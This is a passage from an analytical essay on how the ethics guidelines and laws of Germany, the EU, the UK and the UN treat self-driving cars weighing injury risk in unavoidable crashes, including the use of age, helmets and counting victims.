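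Kirchmair thinks software may well be able to count the people in danger, but probably won't be able to predict in the near future whether they would suffer life-threatening injuries. The crash-notification systems show that he is right about individuals, but he seems too pessimistic about rough estimates, which the Munich planner computes in a fraction of a millisecond. The ministry's ordinance requires cars to weigh risks according to the state of the art, so manufacturers might have to use injury forecasts if they became reliable enough to be standard.

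### Whether a car may count people

The Ethics Commission justified programming cars to reduce the number of victims by pointing out that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The justification applies only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

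That condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three. If it always spares the group, someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of being hit, compared with 50% if it tosses a coin. Sparing the group is therefore better for people who don't know which of the four they will be. But someone who always walks alone would be hit every time instead of half the time.

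The commission did not accept that one person could be sacrificed to save several. It thought the answer might be different if all of them were already in danger, but its members could not agree.

Legal scholars also disagree. According to Kirchmair, most German scholars think that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity strictly forbids offsetting lives against one another. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on that guarantee in 2006 when it overturned a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked airliners. In Austria, Iris Eisenberger argues that nobody may write an algorithm that chooses to kill the smallest number of people.

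But Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that valuing one life as highly as any number of lives "may only be sustained if such decisions remain textbook fictions". Kirchmair argues that the airliner is a misleading comparison because its passengers would almost certainly die, whereas a car compares probabilities of harm. He thinks the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor requires saving the larger group, though the state's duty to protect life may favour it.

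Kirchmair's distinction works well when every path carries a modest risk, but less well when one path would almost certainly kill someone. He accepts that even then the duty to protect life might favour the larger group.

### Age as a predictor of injury

Age is one of the most useful facts for predicting an injury. DEKRA (2021), a German vehicle-inspection company, reports that people aged 65 and over make up almost 30% of road deaths in the European Union and nearly half of the pedestrians and cyclists killed. It attributes this partly to their greater vulnerability in an identical accident. Sex seems to matter much less. The motoring club ADAC found no difference in outcomes between men and women in frontal crashes. Excluding age could therefore make injury predictions much less accurate, while excluding sex may make little difference.

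Suppose a car has only two paths, one near a pedestrian aged 80 and one near a pedestrian aged 30, and would hit either at the same speed.

| | Near the 80-year-old | Near the 30-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of collision | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance of serious injury, ignoring age | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk, ignoring age | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Chance of serious injury, using age | 0.18 | 0.06 |
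| Risk, using age | 0.090 | 0.036 |

A car that ignores age goes towards the 80-year-old. If the figures that use age are accurate, this makes a serious injury two and a half times as likely as on the other path.

Using age to predict injury is different from using it to value a life. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall mentions a survey in which people put a lower value on the lives of older pedestrians. A car that adopted those values would steer towards the older person, while one that used age only to predict injury would steer away. In a rescue, though, prediction can also work against older people, because formulas such as TRISS predict a lower chance of survival for them.

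The best argument that a car may legally use age only for prediction is that the law forbids "weighting". A car that counted a serious injury to an 80-year-old as much as one to a 30-year-old would not be giving either person extra weight. German law also accepts age as a predictor elsewhere. The Bundestag's *Beitragsbemessung für Senioren in der Kraftfahrtversicherung* explains that equal-treatment law allows insurers to disadvantage people because of their age if there is an objective reason.

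The argument against is stronger here than in insurance, because lives are at stake rather than money. The commission prohibited any distinction by age or physical constitution, which includes frailty. The 30-year-old in the example would also be right to say that the car chose them because they were young.

A rule that allowed prediction but forbade valuation would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a planner multiplies each person's risk (P × H) by a weight w. Tripling the harm estimate H for older people has the same effect on the car's path as tripling their weight w, so an inspector watching the car drive could not tell which had been changed. The German government's bill requires operators to store data such as position, speed and acceleration after accidents and near misses, but not injury estimates. An inspector would have to examine the software, and the ministry's ordinance lets the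 licensing authority demand access to it.

German lawmakers faced a similar problem in 2022, when they wrote rules for rationing intensive care in a pandemic. The rules required doctors to choose between patients by their short-term probability of survival, and barred them from using age or frailty, among other criteria, in their own right. An accurate estimate of survival might still have been lower for a frail patient. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the rules down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to make them, so they do not settle what a car may do.

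The ban on weighting applies only when the car must endanger one life or another. In ordinary driving, a car may have to take age into account. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, and self-driving cars must obey the rules for drivers. So a car might have to give an 80-year-old more room in ordinary driving but ignore their age in an emergency. The situations differ because slowing down for one person delays others by a few seconds, whereas protecting one person in an emergency can mean hitting another.

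### The helmet problem

In Goodall's best-known example, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists. One is wearing a helmet and would probably be hurt less, so a car that minimises injury steers towards that rider. For the same reason, a car choosing between two other vehicles might always hit the one that protects its occupants better.

The car can do this only if its cameras can detect the helmet. Otherwise it would treat both riders alike. Better information reduces the expected injury but puts the whole risk on the rider who took a precaution. It also undermines the commission's argument for reducing the number of victims, because a rider who always wears a helmet knows beforehand which of the two riders they would be.

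Suppose a collision seriously injures 50% of riders without a helmet and 30% of riders with one, and the car chooses at random if the two riders are equally protected. The table shows the first rider's chance of serious injury.

| | Second rider has a helmet | Second rider has no helmet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rider has a helmet | 15% | 30% |
| First rider has no helmet | 0% | 25% |

The two riders face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does, but if neither wears one, each has a 25% chance of serious injury, compared with 15% if both do.

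The effect on helmet use would probably be tiny, because riders have many other kinds of crash. On these figures, a helmet lowers the chance of serious injury by 20 percentage points in an ordinary crash and raises it by at most 15 in one of these dilemmas. Riding without one would make sense only for someone who faced more of these dilemmas than ordinary crashes. The unfairness is a better objection than the incentive, because it applies however rare these dilemmas are.

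German law does not clearly prevent a car from putting people at greater risk because they took a precaution, such as wearing a helmet. The official list of personal characteristics is only a set of examples, so others may count, but a helmet is equipment, and a car's crash protection is not a personal characteristic. Engineers could avoid the problem by using one harm estimate for every motorcyclist, which would be less accurate. The Munich planner already uses one estimate for everyone outside a vehicle, and it also ignores age and sex.

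### Laws and standards elsewhere

Kirchmair quotes the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which repeats the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics and the rule about occupants. Under the regulation, cars should also take the "vulnerability of road users" into account. This is consistent with the ban if it means that pedestrians and cyclists need more protection than people in cars, but it conflicts with the ban if it includes the frailty of a particular pedestrian. A motorcyclist without a helmet is also more vulnerable than one with a helmet, so this wording could lead cars to hit the helmeted rider, the choice Goodall warned about.

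In 2020, an expert group advised the European Commission on the ethics of self-driving cars. Its advice covered reducing physical harm and distributing risk fairly. Kirchmair reports that the group offered no specific solution to dilemmas, partly because a car might struggle to switch from ordinary risk reduction to a separate procedure for dilemmas. The group wanted the public to help decide.

The safety principles under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act does not specify how engineers should score an injury. Waymo's attentive-driver model is one way to turn a human-driver standard like this into a test.

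UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, mainly concerns collisions. A car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation uses a competent and careful driver as a benchmark.

| Text | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| German law and ordinance, 2021 and 2022 | Damage, risk and collisions |
| EU expert report, 2020 | Harm and the distribution of risk |
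| EU regulation, 2022 | Risk and collisions |
| UK Act, 2024 | The safety of a careful driver |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Collisions and a careful driver |

None of these texts requires a car to calculate an individual's chance of survival. In the United States, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas at all in 2023.

A rule about collisions can still require a lot, as a case from Goodall shows. A self-driving car has stopped at a crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. The car could avoid being hit by pulling into the next lane, but the driver might then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. If the car stays, it will absorb much of the impact. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a person in the car's position would usually be allowed to move.

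The German ordinance requires a car to swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving does not endanger anyone else. Moving aside would arguably endanger the pedestrian, and if so, the car has no duty to move. UN Regulation No. 157 similarly says that avoiding one collision must not cause another, but it is debatable whether the car or the distracted driver would be the cause. To apply either condition, the car would have to forecast a crash between two other people, which Gerdes and Thornton had hoped it would not need to do.
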